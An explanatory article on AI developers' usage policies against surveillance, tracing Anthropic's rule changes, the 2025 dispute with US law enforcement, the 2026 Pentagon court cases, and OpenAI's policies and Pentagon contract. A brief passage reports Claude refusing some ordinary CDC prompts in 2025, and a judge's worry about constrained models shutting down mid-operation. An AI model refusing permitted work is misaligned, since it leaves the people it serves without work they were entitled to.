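# AI Developers' Rules Against Surveillance and the 2025 Dispute over Anthropic's Limits on Law Enforcement

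## What usage policies forbid, and how Anthropic's surveillance rule is worded

Companies that build large AI models publish usage policies, also called acceptable use policies, which customers must follow as a condition of access. Most developers use these policies to restrict surveillance in some form, since a model that reads text quickly can also sort thousands of private messages, link names to places and pick out people whom someone wants to watch. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, wrote one of the stricter rules. In September 2025 that rule set off a public dispute with the Trump administration because it frustrated federal law enforcement agencies, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, which drew on reporting by the news site Semafor. A related refusal to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) led to court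 cases in 2026. Much of the argument is about what the rule covers, and Anthropic has reworded it several times.

### A condition of access

A usage policy is binding through a contract. Developers write it into their terms of service or, if they release a model for anyone to download, into the copyright licence. Anthropic includes its policy in its contract with consumers. US government bodies that buy Claude through a reseller accept terms that allow use only in compliance with the policy and require them to answer reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service. The policy can also apply to people who never dealt with the developer. For example, Thomson Reuters, the information company, has reprinted Anthropic's 2023 policy among its own third-party restrictions.

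The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force since 12 November 2026 applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. This includes people using the Claude apps, developers who reach the models through the API (the interface by which one program sends requests to another), customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of any product that contains Claude. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out to German product teams in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that a firm using Claude through Amazon or Google must comply just as a subscriber must.

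The policy is not a law. Anthropic can rewrite it alone, and the usual penalty for breaking it is loss of access. Anthropic also does not need to prove a breach before acting. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the enforcement paragraphs of the last two versions and found that in 2025 Anthropic reserved the right to cut off users when it "learned" of a violation, and in 2026 when it "suspects" one. A usage policy can also forbid what the law permits, which is the root of the dispute with the government. A large customer may instead negotiate a contract with the developer, and its terms may differ from the public policy.

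The policy is also separate from the model's own refusals, though people confuse the two. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests, and separate filters block some outputs, but both rely on what appears in the conversation. The policy governs the user's purpose, which the conversation often doesn't reveal. For example, Claude will alphabetize two hundred names, but if they belong to people the user is secretly tracking, the user has still broken the policy. Anthropic also notes that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

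### From a blanket ban to a list of forbidden purposes

Anthropic has put five versions of its usage policy into effect: in September 2023, twice in June 2024, in September 2025 and in November 2026. The earliest, the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), was the bluntest on policing. It barred all users from targeting or tracking a person's "location, behavior, or communication" without consent, a ban listed under deceptive content. Businesses faced more restrictions. They could not gather information on an individual or group to track them or report on their identity, and the policy gave facial recognition and predictive policing (software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them) as examples. They could not score people by trustworthiness or social behaviour, or use Claude to decide on parole or sentencing. The policy also barred them from using Claude for "any law enforcement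 application".

That last ban had two exceptions, both for US law enforcement organisations. One covered back-office work such as call-centre support, document summarisation and accounting. The other covered analysis of data to find missing persons "and other applications", so long as these did not impair anyone's liberty, civil liberties or human rights. Read literally, "other applications" was so broad that an agency convinced its data analysis harmed nobody's rights could have used the exception for most of its work. The 2023 text had no clause on government censorship, and its only reference to biometrics (measurements of the body such as faces or fingerprints) was its mention of facial recognition.

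Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June of that year, gathered the scattered bans into one section and applied it to individuals as well as businesses. The tracking clause now covered physical location, emotional state and communication. The policy still named facial recognition and predictive policing as examples, and still banned social scoring. It also added bans on building systems that infer people's emotions, identify content for a government to censor, or sort people by biometric data to infer, for example, their race, political opinions or sexual orientation. It kept the ban on police use, worded as "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", with small changes to the exceptions. Anthropic no longer limited them to US agencies, added internal training to the list of back-office uses, and narrowed "other applications" to "other related applications".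 Anthropic's summary for users, *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, described finer risk levels and new disclosure duties but did not mention law enforcement.

Anthropic announced the next rewrite on 15 August 2025 in *Usage policy update* (2025), explaining that the policy's various exceptions had sometimes made it hard to tell which police uses were allowed. The new wording would take effect on 15 September, and Anthropic said it "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". Surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring remained prohibited, and back-office and analytical uses that had been acceptable stayed acceptable. If Anthropic's description is right, the 2024 bans on predictive policing and facial recognition carried over in full. The clauses that Gizmodo quoted from the September text do repeat the older language on criminal justice decisions,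 tracking without consent and government censorship.

The heading, however, changed from "Law Enforcement" in 2024 to "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes" in 2025. The extra word matters more than the announcement suggests, because it reverses the default for police uses that the policy doesn't mention. The 2024 rule forbade every police use except the listed exceptions, whereas the 2025 rule allows any that no clause prohibits. Anthropic's claim of continuity does hold for the central cases, such as accounting, which both versions allow, and facial recognition, which both forbid.

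Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, again presented most of the changes as clarification, and said they drew on patterns of misuse, including surveillance, that the company had seen over the past year. The surveillance section grew considerably. Its tracking clause now covers a person's location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications, associations and property. The clause applies to both live monitoring and "analysis of previously collected data", so going through old records counts as tracking. The section still names facial recognition and predictive policing, and adds "monitoring in law enforcement investigations".

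Two prohibitions go beyond watching people directly. Users may not build or improve tools meant for the forbidden kinds of surveillance, so the rule also covers a software company whose client does the spying. Users also may not identify or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity, or compile dossiers on them, in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them.

The rule on criminal justice decisions also widened. The 2023 and 2024 texts gave parole and sentencing as examples. The 2026 text adds decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, detain and prosecute, and it forbids Claude to make or "suggest" such decisions. For hiring, credit or medical advice, Anthropic accepts Claude's recommendation if a qualified person reviews it and the affected person learns that AI was involved, but it states separately that these safeguards do not make such recommendations acceptable in policing.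 Anthropic permits the use of Claude to determine someone's immigration or asylum status with human review, but forbids a recommendation to detain the same person if it forms part of a law enforcement process.

Some clauses became looser between 2024 and 2026. Social scoring, once banned outright, is now banned only "without notification or their consent". The ban on emotion recognition gained an exception for medical or safety reasons, and a police force could interpret "safety" broadly. The bans on identifying content for government censorship and on biometric sorting have not changed. A catch-all clause still bans any law enforcement application that impairs liberty, civil liberties or human rights.

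For the first time, this section of the policy also has a general list of uses Anthropic does not prohibit: tracking that individuals have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account or an app with an opt-in; aggregated or anonymised analysis; content moderation; authorised security research; legal research and analysis by police or courts; and journalism. All but the consent-based uses are allowed only if they do not serve a forbidden purpose. Responding to the claim that these changes only clarify the policy, Cornelißen pointed out that once a rule is in the text, a client or legal department can hold a product team to it.

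Press accounts of the 2025 dispute, including The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington*, described Anthropic's policy as a ban on "domestic surveillance", and critics faulted the term for vagueness. The phrase does not appear in the policy texts of September 2023, 6 June 2024 or November 2026, or in the heading and clauses that Gizmodo quoted from the 2025 version. Anthropic's wording protects "a person" in any country and restricts employers and spouses as well as governments, so on paper the rule is much broader than the label. The label fits better once one considers the exception for government customers.

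### The government exception

The policy text of 6 June 2024 contains an exception that the 2023 policy lacked, and the 2026 version repeats it word for word. It allows Anthropic to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities if, in "Anthropic's judgment", the contract terms and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms that the policy addresses. The exception does not require outside review or publication of the terms, and it does not limit the customers to the United States or to democracies.

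In June 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions to the company's usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". The exceptions allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity so that diplomats have time to act. They then applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier in the company's scheme for grading models by the danger they could pose. Anthropic wrote that all other restrictions stayed in place, including those on disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

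Foreign intelligence analysis requires studying people's communications and movements without their consent. For an agency whose contract allows such analysis, the surveillance rule still restricts mostly domestic work, which is probably why the policy became known for forbidding domestic surveillance even though it never mentions it. The argument for this arrangement is that a public policy written for millions of users cannot anticipate the lawful duties of an intelligence service. The drawback is that outsiders can read the full general rule and still not know what a given agency may do.

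### A police contractor's three requests

Suppose a private firm working for a US city's police buys API access to Claude on ordinary terms. It wants Claude to summarise witness statements, rank social media accounts by political attitude, and match purchased phone-location data against public posts to list who attended a protest.

The request to summarise the statements raises few problems. The 2023 policy lists document summarisation among the permitted back-office uses, but only for police organisations, so a contractor would have to argue that it is acting in their place. In 2025 Anthropic promised that such uses remained acceptable. The 2026 policy no longer mentions back-office uses, but it does not forbid a plain summary, and it permits legal analysis by law enforcement. If the firm then asks which witness is lying, or whom detectives should look into next, Claude's answer would come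 close to suggesting a decision to investigate, which the 2026 policy forbids.

The 2023 ban on any law enforcement application covered ranking accounts by political attitude. The firm could only have relied on the loose phrase "other applications", and a police list of citizens ordered by opinion would hardly pass the civil-liberties test attached to it. Under the 2025 wording, it is less clear whether the ranking is banned, because reading public posts may not amount to tracking someone's "communication". Anthropic's announcement named profiling among the things it restricts, and *Using agents according to our Usage Policy*, Anthropic's guidance for systems in which Claude acts on its own, rules out profiles based on sensitive characteristics. Both point towards a ban, but neither is the policy itself. The 2026 text settles most of the doubt by covering online activities and associations,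 including in stored data. The biometric clause mentions political opinions but does not cover this ranking, since it applies only to inferences from the body. The firm could still do aggregated work, such as measuring what share of posts about a new bylaw are hostile, as long as the result is not used to single people out.

The 2023 policy prohibited the protest list both as a law enforcement application and as gathering information to report on people's identity. The 2025 wording banned tracking "physical location", so the firm could have made a weak argument that looking up where a phone was on one past afternoon, in data a broker had already collected, was research and not tracking. The 2026 text removes that argument by naming the practice explicitly. Its clause on unmasking also fits the case closely, because location data usually comes with a device number and the purpose of the list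 is to link that number to a person.

The remaining ambiguity is consent, which Anthropic does not define. Its list of permitted uses includes consumer apps "where a user has opted in". Many phone owners have allowed a weather app to share their location, and a data broker will describe the resulting data as consensual. Agreeing to share data with an app surely doesn't mean agreeing to appear on a police list, and the catch-all clause on civil liberties supports that reading. But the policy does not say so explicitly, and in a dispute Anthropic's interpretation is the one that counts.

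### Other developers' clauses

Other developers' clauses tend to be shorter. Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, which is close to Anthropic's basic test. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services has a similar rule on persistent tracking, and in 2024 the company barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. Meta's 2024 terms for its Llama models instead refer to the law, forbidding users to collect or infer sensitive personal information without the rights and consents that the law requires. An agency with statutory authority could therefore satisfy Meta's condition and still breach Google's. OpenAI's term "unauthorized monitoring" also raises the question of whose authorisation counts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights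 of its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that puts no limits on use.

Google's 2018 AI principles also covered the company's own conduct, including a pledge not to pursue technology for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google deleted that pledge, along with one on weapons, and kept only a general commitment to international law and human rights for its own products. Its rule for customers did not change, and businesses using its models still had to obtain consent before monitoring anyone.

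## Anthropic's refusals: the 2025 law-enforcement dispute and the 2026 Pentagon cases

### The Semafor report and what supports it

The dispute over Anthropic's rule became public through a single news story, published by Semafor on 17 September 2025. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic's refusal to allow some law enforcement uses had deepened hostility toward the company inside the Trump administration. Albergotti's sources, two senior officials who spoke anonymously, said Anthropic had recently declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because it would not make an exception for some tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. Albergotti added that Anthropic limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could use Claude, since those agencies conduct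 surveillance. This caused problems for some contractors because, according to the officials, Claude was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work. Anthropic declined to comment.

Part of the officials' account can be checked against Anthropic's public usage policy, which applies to the FBI as it does to every other user. A company representative told Gizmodo that Claude was available across the intelligence community through Claude Gov, a version built for national security customers. An unnamed source told the same outlet that agencies used Claude for work such as cybersecurity, while the usage policy restricted uses related to domestic surveillance. This evidence supports the officials' account of the rule but not their account of the refused requests.

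The claim that Anthropic refused the contractors rests on the two officials' word. Neither Semafor nor Gizmodo named a contractor, a date or a task more specific than surveillance, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic turned down a tool for following protesters or one for sorting the files of a kidnapping case. A federal judge later reviewed Anthropic's history with the government in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Government lawyers had every reason to bring up old grievances at the time, but the 59-page order, which describes a 2025 problem at a public health agency, does not mention the police contractors. That omission is only weak evidence against the officials' account, because the case was about the Pentagon. Anthropic's "no comment" is slight evidence for it, since the company could easily have said so if it had refused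 nobody.

The claim about top secret work has partial support. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the federal court for the Northern District of California. The "High" authorisation that Anthropic's representative cited to Gizmodo is less relevant, because it covers only unclassified information. Only the officials have said that Claude sometimes had no cleared rival of equal quality.

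The requests almost certainly fell under the 2024 version of the rule, with its near-total ban on police use, because the 2025 rewording took effect only two days before the story. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic could refuse a task without deciding that it counted as surveillance. It could perhaps have agreed to looser terms under the government exception, although that clause refers to governmental customers and these requests came from contractors.

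### The objections and the replies

Albergotti faulted the policy for not defining "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement context, which gave Anthropic room to interpret it broadly. The phrase came from the press, not the policy, but the complaint still holds because Anthropic alone decides what the policy's terms cover. A contractor bidding for an ICE project needs to know whether matching names to addresses counts as tracking before it builds anything.

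The best reply to this criticism is that OpenAI's rule was no clearer. Albergotti contrasted Anthropic's rule with OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". He took that ban to imply that OpenAI accepts legal monitoring by police, though the clause does not say so. Police would prefer OpenAI's wording, but only because it permits more. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite added much of the missing detail, though hard cases will remain under any wording.

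The officials also worried that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively, on political grounds. To show this, they would need a comparable request that Anthropic had granted to a customer it preferred, and Albergotti's story contains none. Most of the record suggests otherwise. Anthropic first banned police uses in September 2023, when Joe Biden was president. In July 2025 it accepted a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August it agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. A company trying to obstruct the administration would be unlikely to agree to all this. But the suspicion is hard to disprove, because Anthropic does not have to publish the exceptions it grants and outsiders can't compare how it treats different customers.

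Anthropic and the White House had political differences. The company had opposed a proposed law that would have stopped US states from regulating AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, publicly accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suited it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with a statement stressing the company's government work and its areas of agreement with the administration. Because this dispute was about regulation, it is poor evidence that Anthropic treated police requests differently depending on which party was in power.

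One official complained that Anthropic's position amounted to a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. This is true, and Anthropic said as much in 2026, when it told the court that giving up its essential limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Gizmodo replied that the matter is as much legal as moral, because US law enforcement has carried out surveillance without warrants and a supplier has reason to protect itself. In later negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic also argued that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible, so whether a use is legal is a poor guide to whether it is safe. It further warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, a problem of reliability that a supplier is well placed to judge.

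The objection is stronger as a point about power. Legislators answer to voters for the limits they put on the police, and a software company does not. If agencies have only one good model to choose from, its developer's rules restrict them much as a law would, though nobody voted for those rules. The usual answer is that customers can go elsewhere, but the officials' claim about top secret work was in effect that some could not. The Pentagon, at least, soon had alternatives. In February 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. When an agency has other vendors, a refusal denies it one product but not the capability, so the developer has much less of a veto and its rule protects fewer people from being watched.

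Albergotti objected that traditional software carries no such limits. An agency can use Excel to track weapons as freely as pencils, but it may pay for an AI model and discover afterwards that it cannot use it for certain work. Microsoft itself, however, treats the two kinds of product differently, and bans police facial recognition with Azure OpenAI. One reason for the distinction is that a spreadsheet stores an officer's list of suspects, while a model can read messages and draw up the list itself, which makes its developer more directly involved in the result.

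The complaint about unwelcome surprises is fairer. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome. The complaint applies less to Pentagon systems, where Claude is closer to ordinary software. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on those systems. The only barriers to a forbidden use are the contract and whatever the model has learned to decline.

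### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Albergotti ended by suggesting that Anthropic's politics could eventually hurt its government business. They did so within six months, though in a dispute with the military, not the police. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two that had always been in its Pentagon terms: bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without human control.

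Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. In his memorandum justifying the action against Anthropic, he described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy.

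On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

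### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress had given the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole power to review designations under one of the statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on the other designation on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The statute behind that designation, section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a company openly insisting on a contract term. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government dropped that argument when faced with undisputed evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model.

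Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work. Michael's memorandum said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin set the designation aside and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

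On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, according to the opinion as quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a remote kill switch did not help Anthropic's case either, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. Reuters' *US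 appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

The two statutes explain much of the difference, though not the disagreement over free speech. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute. The D.C. majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for that advocacy. Lin had more to consider, including Trump's post calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". But the Pentagon relied on Michael's memorandum in both cases, and the two courts drew opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motive.

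In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so requires an intentionally subversive and deceptive act. She argued that Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

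The majority's reasoning is also hard to limit to Anthropic, because every developer shapes its models through training. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

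### Where the cases stand and what they leave open

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation stays in force in the meantime.

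In California, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios expected the government to appeal her August judgment as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

Neither court told Anthropic to drop its surveillance limit. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no judge has decided whether that law could force a developer to drop such a limit. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. A developer can therefore keep its limit if it can afford to lose the customer. The courts disagree about how much more the government may take away. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026, a loss few smaller companies could survive.

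The D.C. ruling could also affect the contractors in the 2025 law-enforcement dispute. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority's reading gives officials other than Hegseth the same power. If those officials include the heads of the Justice Department (which runs the FBI) and the Department of Homeland Security (which runs ICE and the Secret Service), they could in principle respond to a refused surveillance request as the Pentagon did.

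The courts have not decided whether a surveillance limit is itself protected speech. Lin protected Anthropic's public argument for its limits, but she expressly did not rule on its claims that the government had discriminated against the content or viewpoint of its speech. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Guariglia (2026) welcomed the judgment for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed briefs supporting Anthropic. But he noted that it left open whether a company's choices about how its technology may be used are protected in their own right. If they are not, a developer that quietly writes a surveillance limit into its contracts has a weaker constitutional defence than one that campaigns for the limit in public. Yet Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that the D.C. ruling could make contractors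 more careful about publicising their disputes with the Pentagon.

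## OpenAI's changing rules and its Pentagon contract

On 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI accepted a version of the "all lawful uses" term that Anthropic had refused, but announced that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass domestic surveillance. Whether the contract both allows all lawful uses and rules out mass domestic surveillance depends on a few qualifying words. Over the previous three years, OpenAI had added and removed similar words in its public usage policy.

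### From consent to "unauthorized"

In 2023 OpenAI's policy was nearly as strict as Anthropic's. According to the summary in *RedAgent* (2024), a paper on automated attacks against language models, it barred "tracking or monitoring an individual without their consent", facial recognition of private individuals and the use of biometrics for identification. It also barred "high risk government decision-making" in law enforcement, criminal justice, migration and asylum. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) quotes a further ban on "military and warfare". The consent rule would have ruled out government tracking of dissidents and most police tracking of suspects, although none of these clauses mentioned political repression.

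OpenAI rewrote the policy on 10 January 2024 and removed the ban on "military and warfare". The new version sorted the rules into three lists, according to Bai's *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (2024). A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, 2024). Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, objected that the new text put legality ahead of safety. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a comparison of 16 company policies, found that OpenAI had moved from detailed categories of operational misuse to more general ones.

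OpenAI moved the surveillance rule to its list for developers building on its API. These developers could not facilitate "spyware, communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals", or use biometric systems, including facial recognition, to identify people. In law enforcement, OpenAI now forbade only automated decisions, so a police force could use the model to help an officer decide.

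The phrase "unauthorized monitoring", which Albergotti read as accepting legal monitoring by police, was still in OpenAI's rules in September 2025. It was unclear whether the authorisation could come from the person watched, a court or legislature, or OpenAI itself. OpenAI had removed the word "consent", which supports the reading that legal authorisation was enough. On that reading, a police force with a warrant would have a judge's authorisation. Where the law requires no warrant, the force would rely on its general powers and in effect authorise itself. But "unauthorized" qualified only "monitoring", so the ban on communications surveillance, as written, covered even a lawful wiretap.

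OpenAI banned accounts that were developing a tool to report on Western protests to Chinese security services. TechSpot reported that the company treated unauthorised monitoring on behalf of governments as a breach of its rules. OpenAI therefore did not accept that the Chinese state could authorise its own monitoring. The clause made no distinction between a Chinese security ministry and the FBI. If OpenAI would have treated the two differently, the reason was its opinion of their governments.

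### The 2025 revisions and the current text

On 29 January 2025 OpenAI added bans on building facial recognition databases without consent, real-time remote biometric identification, classifying people by social behaviour and predicting who will commit crimes. *ARES* (2026), a paper on finding and repairing weaknesses in AI models, quotes the list. OpenAI's bans closely resemble those in the EU's AI Act, which the company explains to customers on a help page. The EU bans took effect four days after OpenAI's revision. OpenAI listed its own bans under the instruction to "comply with applicable laws", so a US police force could argue that they did not apply to it.

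OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October, removed that framing and largely settled who must authorise monitoring. Users could not "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". "Their" most naturally refers to the individuals, so a police force could no longer authorise its own monitoring.

The October text was looser in other ways. It protected only "private or sensitive" information, whereas the 2023 rule covered tracking of any kind. It no longer named spyware or communications surveillance. It banned live biometric identification in public spaces but not matching a suspect's photograph against a police database afterwards. The ban on crime prediction applied only to forecasts "based solely on" personal traits or profiling, so a vendor could try to avoid the ban by also using arrest records. Users also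 now needed OpenAI's approval for "national security or intelligence purposes".

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, extends the approval requirement to law enforcement. Read literally, the rule means a sheriff's office must now ask OpenAI before using ChatGPT to summarise burglary reports. OpenAI may grant approved partners exceptions to certain restrictions, but the policy does not require it to publish them. Approved customers must still follow the policy's ban on mass domestic surveillance. The privacy and biometric bans are otherwise unchanged. The policy also still forbids using the models to interfere with people's exercise of human rights, which is its nearest equivalent to a ban on political repression.

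The Pentagon's terms stay the same, because OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that existing agreements still apply, including any express permissions in them.

### What OpenAI published of the contract

OpenAI released excerpts of its Pentagon agreement on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The excerpts allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". When the Pentagon handles private information in intelligence work, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional bar on unreasonable searches), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Executive Order 12333 on intelligence activities and other authorities. It may not conduct "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Nor may it use the system for domestic law enforcement, except as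 the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the military as police, and other law permit.

These clauses added little, since the Pentagon already had to obey the law and could describe almost any programme with written procedures as constrained. Their main effect was that breaking those laws would also breach the contract, which would let OpenAI terminate it.

Users and employees protested, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the first version had been "opportunistic and sloppy", as the Electronic Frontier Foundation recounted. On 2 March OpenAI announced two additions. One provides that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The other states that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including through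 "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

In surveillance law, "U.S. persons" generally means citizens, permanent residents, and American companies and associations. A foreign student in Chicago is generally not a U.S. person, although watching the student would be domestic surveillance in the ordinary sense.

EFF objected to the qualifiers "consistent with applicable laws" and "intentionally". US agencies have long interpreted surveillance law broadly, and they could keep relying on those interpretations under a promise to follow applicable laws. "Intentionally" sensibly excludes accidents, such as finding an American's name in a foreign document. But agencies also distinguish between the people they target and those whose messages they collect while monitoring the targets, and they could describe a great deal of this incidental collection as unintentional.

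OpenAI described some of the most reassuring terms without publishing their wording. It reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service, but the published clauses contain no such exclusion. OpenAI wrote on its page that those agencies would need "a new agreement" to use it, while Altman wrote in a post reproduced by Townhall that this would need a "follow-on modification" to the existing contract. Fortune (2026) relayed a second-hand account that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, had told an OpenAI researcher that the contract did not cover the intelligence community's work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs intelligence gathering and covert action. Excluding Title 50 work is different from excluding whole agencies, because only some of the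 Defense Intelligence Agency's work comes under Title 50. The Intercept (2026) called OpenAI's messaging that week muddled.

OpenAI also claimed that the contract locks in today's surveillance laws, so later changes in the law could not loosen its limits. The published surveillance clauses cite statutes by name and refer to "applicable" directives, but contain no wording that ties either to its current version. The excerpts specify a particular version only for a directive on autonomous weapons.

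OpenAI's best argument is that it has safeguards beyond the contract's wording. It runs the models in its own cloud, controls their safety systems, and has security-cleared staff involved. It says this lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits, which Anthropic could not do on Pentagon systems. This is an advantage if OpenAI can see enough of the work. But a filter that checks a request to sort a list of names may not reveal where the list came from, and OpenAI has not published contract language guaranteeing that its staff can find out.

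### Three tests of the language

The amendment helps most with location data bought from brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. It did not decide whether the government may buy similar data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for such purchases. Under the February clauses, the Pentagon could have taken the same view and used OpenAI's model to trace an American's movements.

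The March language mentions commercially acquired data, so it appears to forbid something the agencies consider legal. The Pentagon could reply that "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to illegal tracking. That reading would leave the reference to purchased data with little purpose, and courts usually try to give every term of a contract some effect. Deciding what counts as deliberate is harder. An analyst searching for foreign spies might have the model examine the movements of every phone that passed a naval base. The search would cover thousands of Americans, even though the analyst had no particular American in mind.

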